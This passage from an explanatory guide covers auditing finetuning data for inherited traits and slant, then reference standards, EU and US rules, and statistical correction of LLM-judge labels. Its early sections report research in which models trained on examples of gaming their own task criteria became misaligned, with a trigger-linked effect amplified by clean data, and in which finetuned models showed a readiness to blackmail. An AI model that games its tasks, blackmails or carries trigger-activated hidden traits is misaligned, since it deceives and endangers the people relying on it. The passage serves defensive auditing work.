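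*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports a counterexample from finance. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45 points higher for censorship on China-sensitive questions than on matched controls, but American models trained on its answers about finance did not become more censored. Yu and colleagues work for CTGT, which promotes its own finance models and so has an interest in the result. The result is still plausible, because the models were unrelated and finance questions give a teacher model few occasions to avoid a political subject.

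Across all this work, the general lesson is that planted traits can survive data-level filtering.

### When clean data strengthens the effect

Testing a doubtful batch by itself can underestimate the influence it will have when mixed with other data. Mixing in good data often weakens that influence, and Graham and colleagues found that generic data weakened the political shifts they studied. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data made a hidden effect much stronger.

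In one test, they finetuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on examples of a model gaming the criteria for its own tasks, all with the same unusual instruction. The finetuned model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions that came with that instruction, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When clean examples replaced most of the bad ones in a dataset of the same size, the figure was 15.7%. With an ordinary instruction, the model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers to only 4.5% of questions, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem either.

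In another test, finetuning on outdated bird names alone led the model to adopt a nineteenth-century persona in about 8% of answers. Adding modern bird names to the data raised this to about 72%, again only when prompts contained a feature that had marked the outdated examples. Clarke and colleagues consider the LLM judge lenient, but its leniency can't easily explain a difference this large.

They call the distinguishing feature a trigger and explain the effect with a regression, a simple statistical model that divides credit for an outcome among possible causes. In the bad data, the trait always appears together with both the task and the trigger, so training cannot tell which one it belongs to. Crediting the task takes a smaller change to the model, so the task gets the credit, and little of the trait appears in conversations about other things. Clean examples contain the same task without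 the trait. They rule the task out, and the credit moves to the trigger. The share of the trait that then appears whenever the trigger is present is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ is the number of examples that carry the trait, $n_c$ the number of clean ones, and $q$ how closely the clean examples resemble the others, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists crediting the task and the trigger, with $a$ much smaller than $c$.

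Suppose the bank's 1,200 model-written answers carry a trait and all open with the same greeting, while the other 2,800 answers have neither the trait nor the greeting. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values ($a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$), the 1,200 answers alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding the other 2,800 raises $L$ to 0.36 if they match the task perfectly and leaves it at 0.03 if they are unrelated. A batch could therefore pass a trial run alone and still cause trouble in the finished dataset, though these figures are not a forecast for any real bank.

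The experiments roughly follow this pattern. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the matching clean examples with a common set of general instructions, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 15.7% to 9.7%. With maths word problems it fell to 6.0%, no higher than without any clean data. Coding tasks and questions on science and logic gave rates in between. The regression cannot explain why a large enough amount of bad data sometimes works without any clean data. The language-model experiments used two small models and data the researchers had constructed, so nobody knows how often this happens by accident.

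Because this is possible, the bank should audit the final mixture as well as each part, and repeat the audit if anyone later removes, adds or rebalances examples. Its test questions should sometimes include the features that mark each source, such as a greeting, a template or a system prompt. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising such features before mixing sources, but they haven't tested this as a remedy.

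### Where the data came from

The text may not reveal a trait, so the history of the data is also evidence. According to Live Science, Cloud and colleagues write that safety evaluations may need to cover "the origins of models and training data".

1. Which model wrote it? The answer should include the exact version and any earlier finetuning. Old chat logs may contain replies from a previous chatbot, and contractors may have used one without saying so.
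2. Under what instructions? The bank needs the full system prompt and the prompts used to generate, select or rank the examples. These suggest which traits to test for, but they won't reveal a trait that the teacher already had.
3. Is that model related to the one the bank will train? The concern is greatest when they are the same model or two finetuned versions of one open-weight model. A large and a small model from the same developer may also be related, and if the developer won't say, it is safer to assume that they are.

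Tests based on these answers shouldn't be too narrow. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one, so a test for the original trait alone can miss it. Direct questions can also miss a trait. Many of the students that Feng and colleagues trained answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but brought up the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

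If the origin of a batch looks doubtful, deleting examples may not be enough. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini models acquire in finetuning, including confusion about dates and a readiness to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Dropping some small sets of prompts from the data left these two traits in place, but having a different teacher model answer the same prompts removed them. The bank could likewise have an unrelated model answer its 1,200 prompts again, then compare trial runs on the full dataset with the original answers and with the new ones.

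## Choosing the standard by which slant is judged

Suppose the bank counts the stances in its 1,000 answers about financial trouble and finds that 620 stress the customer's responsibility (stance A) and 380 the lender's (stance B). Without a reference standard, the bank cannot tell whether 620 is too many, too few or about right. Even a 500/500 split could be slanted. If 800 of the questions described mistakes by the bank, 500 answers stressing the customer's responsibility would be far too many.

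### Five possible standards

The easiest standard to apply is the original model's own outlook. The bank asks the model the same 1,000 questions before finetuning and counts the stances in its answers. This suits an organisation that wants to change only the model's tone or product knowledge. But the original model has leanings of its own. *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models* (Korver, Mostagir and Reda, 2026) cites earlier research in which many models' answers were closer to the views of liberal, college-educated Americans than to those of the average American. This standard counts even a correction of such leanings as slant, so the "balanced" economics data that moved GPT-4.1 to the right would fail.

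A bank that serves the general public might prefer public opinion, measured by a survey, as the standard. No employee or developer then decides which views are normal. But a majority can be wrong about facts or unfair to a minority, and the result depends on whom the bank asks: all adults, its own customers, or only customers who have missed a payment. Survey questions also tend to be general, since a pollster can ask who is usually to blame for debt but can't ask about a thousand separate situations.

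Expert consensus works best for questions that have a correct answer. Debt advisers know which steps tend to keep people out of arrears, and consumer lawyers know what a lender must offer. But their knowledge doesn't settle questions of value. An adviser may know how often a later payment date prevents a default, but whether the bank owes the customer that change is partly a question of fairness. The consensus also depends on which experts are chosen, since a panel of credit-risk managers might disagree with a panel from a debt charity.

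An even split between sides needs no survey or panel, and neither side can complain that it got less space. It makes sense when a question has two serious answers and the evidence doesn't favour either. But someone has to decide what the sides are, and some sides don't deserve equal space.

Finally, the organisation can write a policy on how the assistant should answer. Of the five standards, this one most directly expresses what the organisation wants, and a reviewer can apply it to single answers as well as totals. A reviewer can also inspect the policy itself. Out of Control's *How to Prevent Woke AI*, a newsletter post that is largely impressionistic by its own account, rates manipulation through finetuning as fairly easy for insiders to trace, because they can read the instructions behind it. Outsiders can read them only if the company publishes them. The main fault of a written policy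 is that it can itself be slanted. If the bank's policy is self-serving, data that follows it will pass the audit.

The table applies all five standards to the same 620 answers, with invented figures for what each would expect.

| Standard | How the bank applies it | Stance A answers expected | Verdict on 620 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Puts the same questions to the model before finetuning | 450 | Slanted towards A by 170 |
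| Public opinion | Surveys its customers on typical cases | 610 | No clear slant |
| Expert consensus | Asks a panel of debt advisers | 300 | Slanted towards A by 320 |
| Even split | Expects equal numbers | 500 | Slanted towards A by 120 |
| Written policy | Starts with the customer's obligations unless the bank contributed to the problem | 800 | Slanted towards B by 180 |

More careful counting wouldn't make these verdicts agree, because they are based on different standards. The widest gap, between the policy and the debt advisers, may be the most useful result in the table. It suggests that the bank's policy is much harder on customers than professional advice would be, and the bank's managers should know this before they train a model.

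A file can have the matching total of 800 stance A answers and still break the written policy if any of those answers involve customers whom the bank wrongly charged.

### Why an even split can be the wrong aim

Raw milk is less safe than pasteurised milk because pasteurisation kills bacteria such as *Salmonella* and *Listeria*, which can make people seriously ill. If a food company's dataset had 100 answers about whether the two are equally safe, an even split would require 50 of them to be false.

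The company could instead have every answer present both views at equal length, but this also misleads. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "both-sidesism" for this problem, in which equal treatment can make a less credible view look as well founded as its rival. Expert consensus is the right standard for this question, and by that standard 100 answers on one side show no slant.

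Whether shops should be free to sell raw milk is a value question that involves weighing consumer choice against public health, so a balanced answer is reasonable if it gets the risks right. An auditor therefore needs to separate factual questions from value questions before choosing a standard for either. In the bank's data, whether a fee matches the contract is a factual question. If an answer wrongly tells a customer that no refund is possible, the auditor should record an error, even if another answer makes the opposite error.

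Models can also be too even-handed about values. Fisher and colleagues wrote 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and turned them into questions that, in their view, called for a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gave several sides in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o labelled the answers and a human check of a small sample found 75% agreement. The researchers also acknowledge that their choice of desired answers was subjective. Someone who thinks a particular right is open to debate would score the same answers differently.

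### Values that the organisation means to teach

Every useful adaptation dataset teaches some values. The bank wants its assistant to be honest about charges and patient with worried customers, and an audit should not count this against the data. Solaiman and Dennison built their dataset solely to change the model's values. Some organisations even want a partisan model, and Korver and colleagues give political campaigns, partisan media and advocacy groups as examples.

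The audit should look for values that nobody decided to teach. To recognise them, the bank has to write down the values it wants the model to learn before anyone counts stances in the data. It should also list the subjects on which finetuning should leave the model's outlook unchanged, such as welfare or criminal sentencing. Some patterns will fall outside both lists. For example, many answers might treat saving as a sign of good character. The auditor should then ask the bank to adopt that value openly or remove it from the data.

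Even an intended value can have effects that the organisation doesn't want. A campaign may want a partisan speechwriter, for example, but probably not one that invents statistics. Korver and colleagues tested nine models that they had aligned with a political ideology by finetuning or by telling the model to play a role. The more strongly aligned models showed more bias against opponents, including angry and toxic language, and gave less truthful answers. The finetuned models were less biased than the role-playing ones but made up more facts.

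For these reasons, the bank should probably use more than one standard:

- Expert consensus for questions of fact.
- The written policy for value questions that the assistant will have to deal with.
- The original model's outlook for subjects that the bank has no reason to touch.

The bank can then use public opinion and the even split to check the policy itself. If the policy differs sharply from what customers think, the bank may still keep it, but it should be able to explain why.

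Whoever is accountable for the assistant's advice should choose among these five standards. At the bank, that might be the head of customer policy, together with staff who handle compliance and complaints. The auditor can propose standards but shouldn't make the final decision, and neither should the team that produced the data, because it would be judging its own work. Customers are affected by the result, so a customer panel or a debt charity should be able to comment. The bank should also settle the standard before it sees the count, because anyone who chooses afterwards can usually find one that the data meets.

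### Can a model be politically neutral?

Some organisations will want to avoid choosing a standard by asking for a neutral model. Fisher and colleagues argue that no such model is possible, if neutrality means not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Part of their argument is philosophical. The ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. The middle of the political spectrum isn't neutral, because moderate views are political views too. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. It would also be impossible to confirm that a model was neutral, because the consequences of its answers are uncertain and nobody can fully know its developers' intentions.

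The rest of the argument is technical. People write and select the training data, so it reflects their biases. A model's word choice is also partly random, so a model that is neutral on average can still favor one side in a particular answer.

Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or label its answer as one-sided. Across many conversations, a system can treat all users alike, mirror each user's outlook, or come with documentation of its leanings. The eighth approach relies on users having a choice of many systems with different biases.

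These approaches can conflict. A system that mirrors each user's outlook cannot also treat all users alike, and a model that refuses political questions is fair but not much help. For the bank, equal treatment is probably the easiest to check. Fisher and colleagues write it as

$$M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L)$$

where $M(x)$ is the system's set of answers to question $x$, and $K$ and $L$ are two sets of details about the user. The bank could look for pairs of customers with the same problem, one a student and the other a business owner, and compare the stances in their answers. This requires no view on who is responsible for a missed payment. It also can't detect a dataset that blames every customer equally.

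Fisher and colleagues discuss several replies to their position, including that a more modest kind of neutrality is possible. On this view, a policy doesn't have to affect all outlooks equally, as long as its justification doesn't assume that one way of life is better than the others. The bank could defend a rule such as "explain the fee, then the options" without claiming that thrift is a virtue. This is a good reply for anyone who accepts the value of tolerance it depends on. It is less useful to an auditor, because it concerns the reasons for a policy and the dataset contains only the results.

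Other replies are about whether even approximate neutrality is worth pursuing. Many people prefer a model that shares their views, and private companies have a right to express their own. Covering every side can also overwhelm readers or include poor information. These objections have some force against a rule requiring all models to be balanced, but much less against an organisation that chooses balance for its own assistant.

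Auditing can still work if the impossibility argument is right, because an auditor can report that the bank's data has 120 more stance A answers than an even split would, without claiming that an even split is neutral. The report should name the standard it uses and not call the data "neutral" or "unbiased" without one.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act regulates training data directly, but only for the systems it classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage their training, validation and testing data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This includes the data's origin, its labelling, and assumptions about what it is supposed to represent. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026.

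Providers must also look for biases and take steps against them, but only those likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. A general lean towards stance A is unlikely to qualify, but a tendency to blame customers with foreign names more often than others could.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. An assistant that only explains fees probably isn't covered by Annex III, but it could be if the bank later used it to help decide who gets a loan. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that such repurposing can trigger new obligations.

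The July 2026 amendments also make some audits easier. Checking for discrimination can require sensitive personal data, such as customers' ethnic origin. Previously, a permission to process such data for detecting and correcting bias covered only providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends it to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI, who can rely on it only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

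Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those that banks finetune, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies such a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the company has to document only its changes and new training data. The underlying guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

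The bank won't come close to this threshold. Suppose it trains a 70-billion-parameter model on its 4,000 pairs, at 500 tokens (short pieces of text) per pair, and goes through the data three times. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this takes about $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations. The law firm Freshfields describes fallback thresholds for companies that can't estimate the original computation. The lower one is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, about 13,000 times what the bank would use.

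The amount of computation used in finetuning is a poor measure of how far a model's outlook has moved, since it took few examples to shift GPT-4.1. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, reports that finetuning on fairly small datasets has also materially changed models' capabilities. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models instead of relying on computation. They leave policymakers to decide how large a change should count. They also doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far a given amount of finetuning can change a model's behaviour.

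### What US agencies require of vendors

In the United States, the most direct rules on ideological slant apply to federal purchasing. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo issued by the White House budget office (OMB) on 11 December 2025, sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the models' answers unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them.

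The requirement has applied to new solicitations and orders since the memo's date. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and they should amend existing contracts where practicable. The Department of Energy (2026), for example, addressed the memo in its May procurement guidance. National security systems are exempt, and the memo expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

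Vendors must at least supply an acceptable use policy, summary documentation of the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency may ask for more, including the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests. If the vendor didn't develop the model itself, the agency may also ask about any finetuning the vendor has added, although the memo doesn't require an audit of the training examples.

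The two principles are hard to apply to accidental slant. The ban on encoding judgments covers only intentional acts, and the broader neutrality requirement has no reference standard or numerical test. Vendors can therefore choose their own measure. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. An agency that wants a meaningful answer should ask which standard the vendor used and what the result would have been under another.

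## Measuring the distribution of stances in a dataset

The last section assumed that 620 answers took stance A. To get a real figure, the bank has to label the stance of each answer. An LLM judge can label all 1,000 quickly, but it makes mistakes, and they tend to favour one side. So people should also label a random sample of the answers, and the auditor can use their labels to correct the judge's count.

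### From value questions to a codebook

The auditor starts by listing value questions. For the bank, most of these come from the values it wants to teach and the subjects it doesn't want finetuning to affect. Each question has to be narrow enough for two readers to agree on a text's stance. "Is this answer fair?" is too vague, but "Does this answer put the responsibility mainly on the customer or on the lender?" can work. Finding patterns that nobody thought to list requires other methods.

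The next step is to find the items that bear on each question. A keyword search for "arrears" or "late fee" is quick but misses answers that use other words. In *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025) used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They selected documents whose embeddings were close to those of sample statements on eight policy issues.

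Any search will miss something, so the auditor should also read a random sample of the items the search rejected. If a group makes up a share $f$ of the data, the chance that $n$ random items include none of it is $(1-f)^n$. For a group that makes up 1%, it takes 299 random items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one item from the group. For a group that makes up 2%, which was enough slanted data to have an effect in some of the finetuning experiments, it takes 149.

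Suppose the bank reads 299 of its 3,000 routine answers and finds none that takes a side on financial responsibility. It can then be fairly confident that fewer than about 30 of the 3,000 do, provided the reader would recognise such an answer. The rule is only for detecting a group, since one or two examples in a sample are too few to estimate the group's size precisely.

The auditor then writes a codebook, the set of labelling rules that both the judge and the human labellers follow. It lists the questions, the permitted labels and their definitions, and some borderline examples. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) uses a five-point scale that runs from siding entirely with one pole to siding entirely with the other, with a separate label for refusals. An adaptation dataset also needs separate labels for "takes no stance", such as an answer that only states a fee, and "presents both sides",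 such as an answer that gives the arguments on each side about who should pay it.

Definitions affect the labels, though perhaps less than one might expect. When *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) removed the definition of neutrality from its judges' instructions, 86% of the labels stayed the same. Some of the other 14% may have changed only because of variation between runs.

Before using the judge, the auditor should have two people label the same items independently. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Ceron and colleagues' two annotators reached 0.81 on restrictive migration policy but only 0.39 on liberal economic policy. With agreement as low as 0.39, the question or the codebook probably needs more work, because the judge has no clear human answer to match.

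### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose the judge labels a random 400 of the bank's 1,000 answers about financial trouble and labels 240 of them, or 60%, as stance A. People then label some of the answers without seeing the judge's labels. Comparing their labels with the judge's shows that the judge correctly labels 95% of stance A answers (its sensitivity, treating A as the "positive" label) and 70% of stance B answers (its specificity), labelling the other 30% as stance A.

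The observed share of A therefore has two parts, the A answers that the judge gets right and the B answers that it gets wrong:

$$\text{observed share} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true share} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true share})$$

Solving for the true share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.60 + 0.70 - 1}{0.95 + 0.70 - 1} \approx 0.46$$

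The result is easy to check. If about 185 of the 400 answers really take stance A, the judge labels about 175 of them A, along with about 65 of the 215 stance B answers, for a total of 240.

The 95% sampling interval runs from roughly 39% to 54%, which includes 50%, so the apparent lean towards A disappears. Some of the bank's other conclusions change too. The raw 60% was very close to the 61% that the bank's customers were supposed to favour, but the corrected share is below it. The corrected share is still far below the 80% the written policy calls for and above the debt advisers' 30%.

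This interval treats the judge's two error rates as known exactly, but they are estimates as well. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply Rogan and Gladen's correction to LLM judges and include this extra uncertainty. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected share is

$$\frac{1}{(s_A + s_B - 1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + t^2\,\frac{s_A(1-s_A)}{m_A} + (1-t)^2\,\frac{s_B(1-s_B)}{m_B}\right]$$

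where $p$ is the observed share among the judge's $n$ labels, $t$ is the corrected share, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the sensitivity and specificity, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the numbers of A and B answers that people labelled. If the error rates come from 200 other random answers, the bank's interval widens to about 35% to 57%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gets its intervals by simulation instead, redrawing the data and both error rates thousands of times and correcting the count each time.

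### When the correction fails

The correction divides by Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The bank's judge scores 0.65. If it scored 0.25, the sampling interval alone would extend about 19 points on each side of the estimate, and the count would be almost useless.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the index can vary widely with the origin of the text. One judge that marked biology answers scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Applying the same error rates to both sets of answers can reverse the apparent difference between them. The bank would face this problem if it compared its dataset with the original model's answers, so people should label a random sample of each. The judge may also be more accurate on help pages than on chat logs,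 in which case each source needs its own error rates.

Rare stances are especially hard to measure. With a specificity of 0.70, the judge would label about 30% of examples as stance A even in a file that had none. A judge with low sensitivity would instead undercount the stance. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge that missed most of the faults in its material, and points out that a count near zero from such a judge gives almost no information about the true number.

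A judge's total can match the human total even when the judge mislabels many examples. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small open models as labellers of tweets. One of them, Zephyr, estimated that 43.0% of a set of tweets were hate speech, which was exactly the correct share. But it had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and the two errors cancelled out. They wouldn't cancel in a set with a different share of hate speech, so the auditor should report both error rates.

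### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. This wastes information, because the human labels also directly measure the share of A. Prediction-powered inference, from the 2023 paper of the same name by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, uses them for both purposes. It is designed to give valid intervals without any assumptions about the model that labels the data.

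Suppose people label a random 200 of the bank's 1,000 answers and the judge labels all 1,000. The judge finds 60% A among the 800 that people didn't read. Among the 200 that they did read, it finds 61% and they find 47%, so it overstates the share by 14 points. Subtracting 14 from 60 gives 46%. The general formula is

$$\hat{t} = \lambda J_{800} + \left(H_{200} - \lambda J_{200}\right)$$

where $J_{800}$ and $J_{200}$ are the judge's shares of A in the two groups, $H_{200}$ is the human share, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the judge's labels get. The calculation above uses $\lambda = 1$, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge entirely. *PPI++* (2023) introduces a way of choosing the weight automatically, so that the result is essentially never worse than using human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that, for any fixed weight, the estimate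 stays unbiased even if the judge is biased.

The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for the bank, treating its answers as a sample from a much larger supply.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±9.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, $\lambda = 1$ | ±6.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight (about 0.54) | ±5.6 points |

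With a judge this inaccurate, the bank would do better to ignore the judge's labels than to use the Rogan–Gladen correction. Similarly, Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two models gave the better answer, and none gave a more precise corrected result than human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction for a large random sample.

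The older Rogan–Gladen correction has one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which needs the human-labelled answers to be representative of the dataset. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the auditor deliberately collected equal numbers of A and B answers, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction still works as long as the judge's error rates haven't changed. For most audits, the simplest solution is to choose the human-labelled answers at random from the dataset.

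Sometimes the auditor wants people to read more of one part of the data, such as the model-written answers. *Design-based supervised learning* allows this, provided that the auditor sets each answer's chance of human reading in advance. It replaces the judge's label $j_i$ for answer $i$ with

$$\tilde{y}_i = j_i + \frac{r_i}{h_i}\,(y_i - j_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the human label, $r_i$ is 1 if someone read the answer and 0 if not, and $h_i$ is the chance that someone would. If people read one chat log in ten, each error they find there counts ten times, because it stands for about nine more in the logs they didn't read.

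The bank can use these adjusted values in a regression, for example to see whether stance depends on tone after controlling for the source. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, reports low bias and roughly accurate confidence intervals across 18 text-labelling tasks. The adjusted values are only useful for estimating totals and relationships, and don't show the correct label for any answer that people haven't read.

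### The political lean of LLM judges

The bank's judge mislabels stance B as stance A six times as often as the reverse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) classifies this consistent distortion as systematic rather than random error, and describes how it can bias results even when overall agreement with people is high.

Model judges often skew their labels towards the middle, which makes a one-sided dataset look more balanced than it is. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models label 12,000 news articles, divided equally between left, centre and right. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the reference labels 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and the commercial models all overused the "centre" label. In Kotte's study, 67.5% of a set of tweets opposed abortion, but the three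 small models labelled only 28% to 44% of them that way. None of the four prompts Kotte tried fixed the problem consistently.

Other results are much better. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score 250 news segments from liberal to conservative. Its scores correlated at 0.92 with the average score from three trained human raters. An older type of classifier, trained on phrases that members of Congress use, reached only 0.225, so an off-the-shelf slant detector isn't a safe substitute.

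These results probably differ partly because of the reference labels. Dutta and colleagues' raters scored the same segments for the same purpose, but Kennedy and colleagues couldn't confirm that their prompt matched the guidance behind the labels in their news dataset. The difficulty of the text matters too. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.63 between a panel of three judges and human raters, on answers chosen because the judges disagreed about them most. The bank can't assume that a judge that did well on television news will do well on advice about overdrafts.

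Names in the text also affect the labels a judge assigns. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, had four models label 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos, with and without a party name. Attributing a statement to the Greens raised the chance of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points. Attributing it to the far-right Freedom Party raised the chance of a "negative" label by 17.2 points. Human labellers in the original experiment reacted only to the parties at the extremes, but the models also reacted to the moderate ones. The auditor should therefore remove names and sources before the judge sees the text, unless the stance makes no sense without them.

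A judge may also overrate its own writing. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a model from Cohere rated its own answers as even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than other judges did for the same answers. The bank shouldn't have its 1,200 synthetic answers judged by the model that wrote them.

A simple way to check the judge for a lean is to give it control texts. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three judges a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced response. On average, they scored the left-leaning response 50, the right-leaning one −62 and the balanced one 16, so they evidently read the balanced one as slightly left. Three texts are too few to prove much, and the balanced one may not have been perfectly balanced. But the bank could write 20 pairs of answers that differ only in whom they hold responsible and see whether the judge makes more mistakes on one side.

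Using several judges also helps. Dutta and colleagues repeated their analysis with Grok, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek models, which are said to have different political leanings. The scores differed in scale and average, but the main findings were the same. *Poli-Bias* (2026) adds a second judge from another model family and hides country names, which made little difference in that case.

Agreement between judges is still weak evidence of accuracy, because most leading models lean somewhat left and could share the same error. Only human labels can reveal a shared error. People have leanings too, so the bank should choose labellers who are likely to disagree, such as collections staff and debt advisers, and report how often they disagree.

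Even after these precautions, the size of a slant is less certain than its direction. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, compared human and machine labels of news articles and found that the machine labels could show the direction of an effect but often exaggerated its size.

### Framing, omission and source mix

A single score per answer misses much of the slant in the bank's data. Dutta and colleagues split partisanship in television news into eight features. Six are about the two US parties: negative sentiment towards each party, reinforcement of its views, and blame placed on it. The other two are inflammatory language and a focus on facts. Together the eight features explained 73% of the variation in partisanship scores.

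They also showed differences that the overall score had hidden. Fox News reinforced Republican views in 69.8% of its segments and was negative about Democratic views in 61.6%. MSNBC was negative about Republican views in 52.5% of its segments and reinforced Democratic views in 39.3%.

The bank can measure framing in the same way, with yes-or-no questions such as:

- Does the answer open with what the customer should have done?
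- Does it describe the fee as a consequence of the customer's choice?
- Does it give a step that the bank could take?

Each question needs its own human check, because a judge that recognises an opening line easily may be poor at detecting blame.

To measure omission, the auditor needs a list of relevant facts from someone who knows the products. For each fact, the auditor calculates the share of answers that include it, counting only answers where it applies. If 150 answers are about refundable overdraft charges and only six mention the refund, the inclusion rate is 4%. Counting over all 4,000 pairs would make this rate meaningless, since most of them have nothing to do with overdrafts.

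Measuring topic selection requires comparing the dataset with something outside it, such as a log of what customers ask. In the television data, the broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC were close to neutral partly because they spent about 75% of their airtime on crime and miscellaneous subjects, the least partisan categories on every station. A bank dataset can likewise look balanced because it contains no complaints.

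The auditor should also break every count down by source. If 46% of all examples take stance A, for instance, the rate could be 70% in old chat logs and 25% in model-written answers. The breakdown would show which batch needs attention, and also that the stance is correlated with any features that mark that batch, such as a greeting.

### Comparing with the standard topic by topic

Slants on different topics can cancel out in the overall figure. If 70% of the bank's answers on missed payments and 30% of its answers on overdrafts take stance A, an equal number of each gives 50% overall. The auditor therefore has to compare the data with the reference standard separately for each topic.

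With two labels, the difference in shares is enough. With a longer scale, averages can mislead. A topic on which half the answers entirely blame the customer and half entirely blame the bank has the same average as one on which every answer is neutral. The Wasserstein distance can tell them apart. It measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. For an ordered scale with $K$ points, a version that runs from 0 to 1 is

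$$W = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_k - G_k\right|$$

where $F_k$ is the share of the dataset's labels at or below point $k$, and $G_k$ is the same share in the reference standard. In the example, $W$ is 0.5 even though the averages are equal. The distance doesn't show direction, so the auditor should report the average next to it. It is also rarely exactly zero in a small sample, even when there is no slant, and needs a confidence interval or a significance test.

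*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) uses a normalised version of this distance to compare six models' answers with those of Americans in opinion surveys. The models were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of all 1,540 questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most. As with OpinionsQA, the questions on which the parties mostly agree lower the overall figure.

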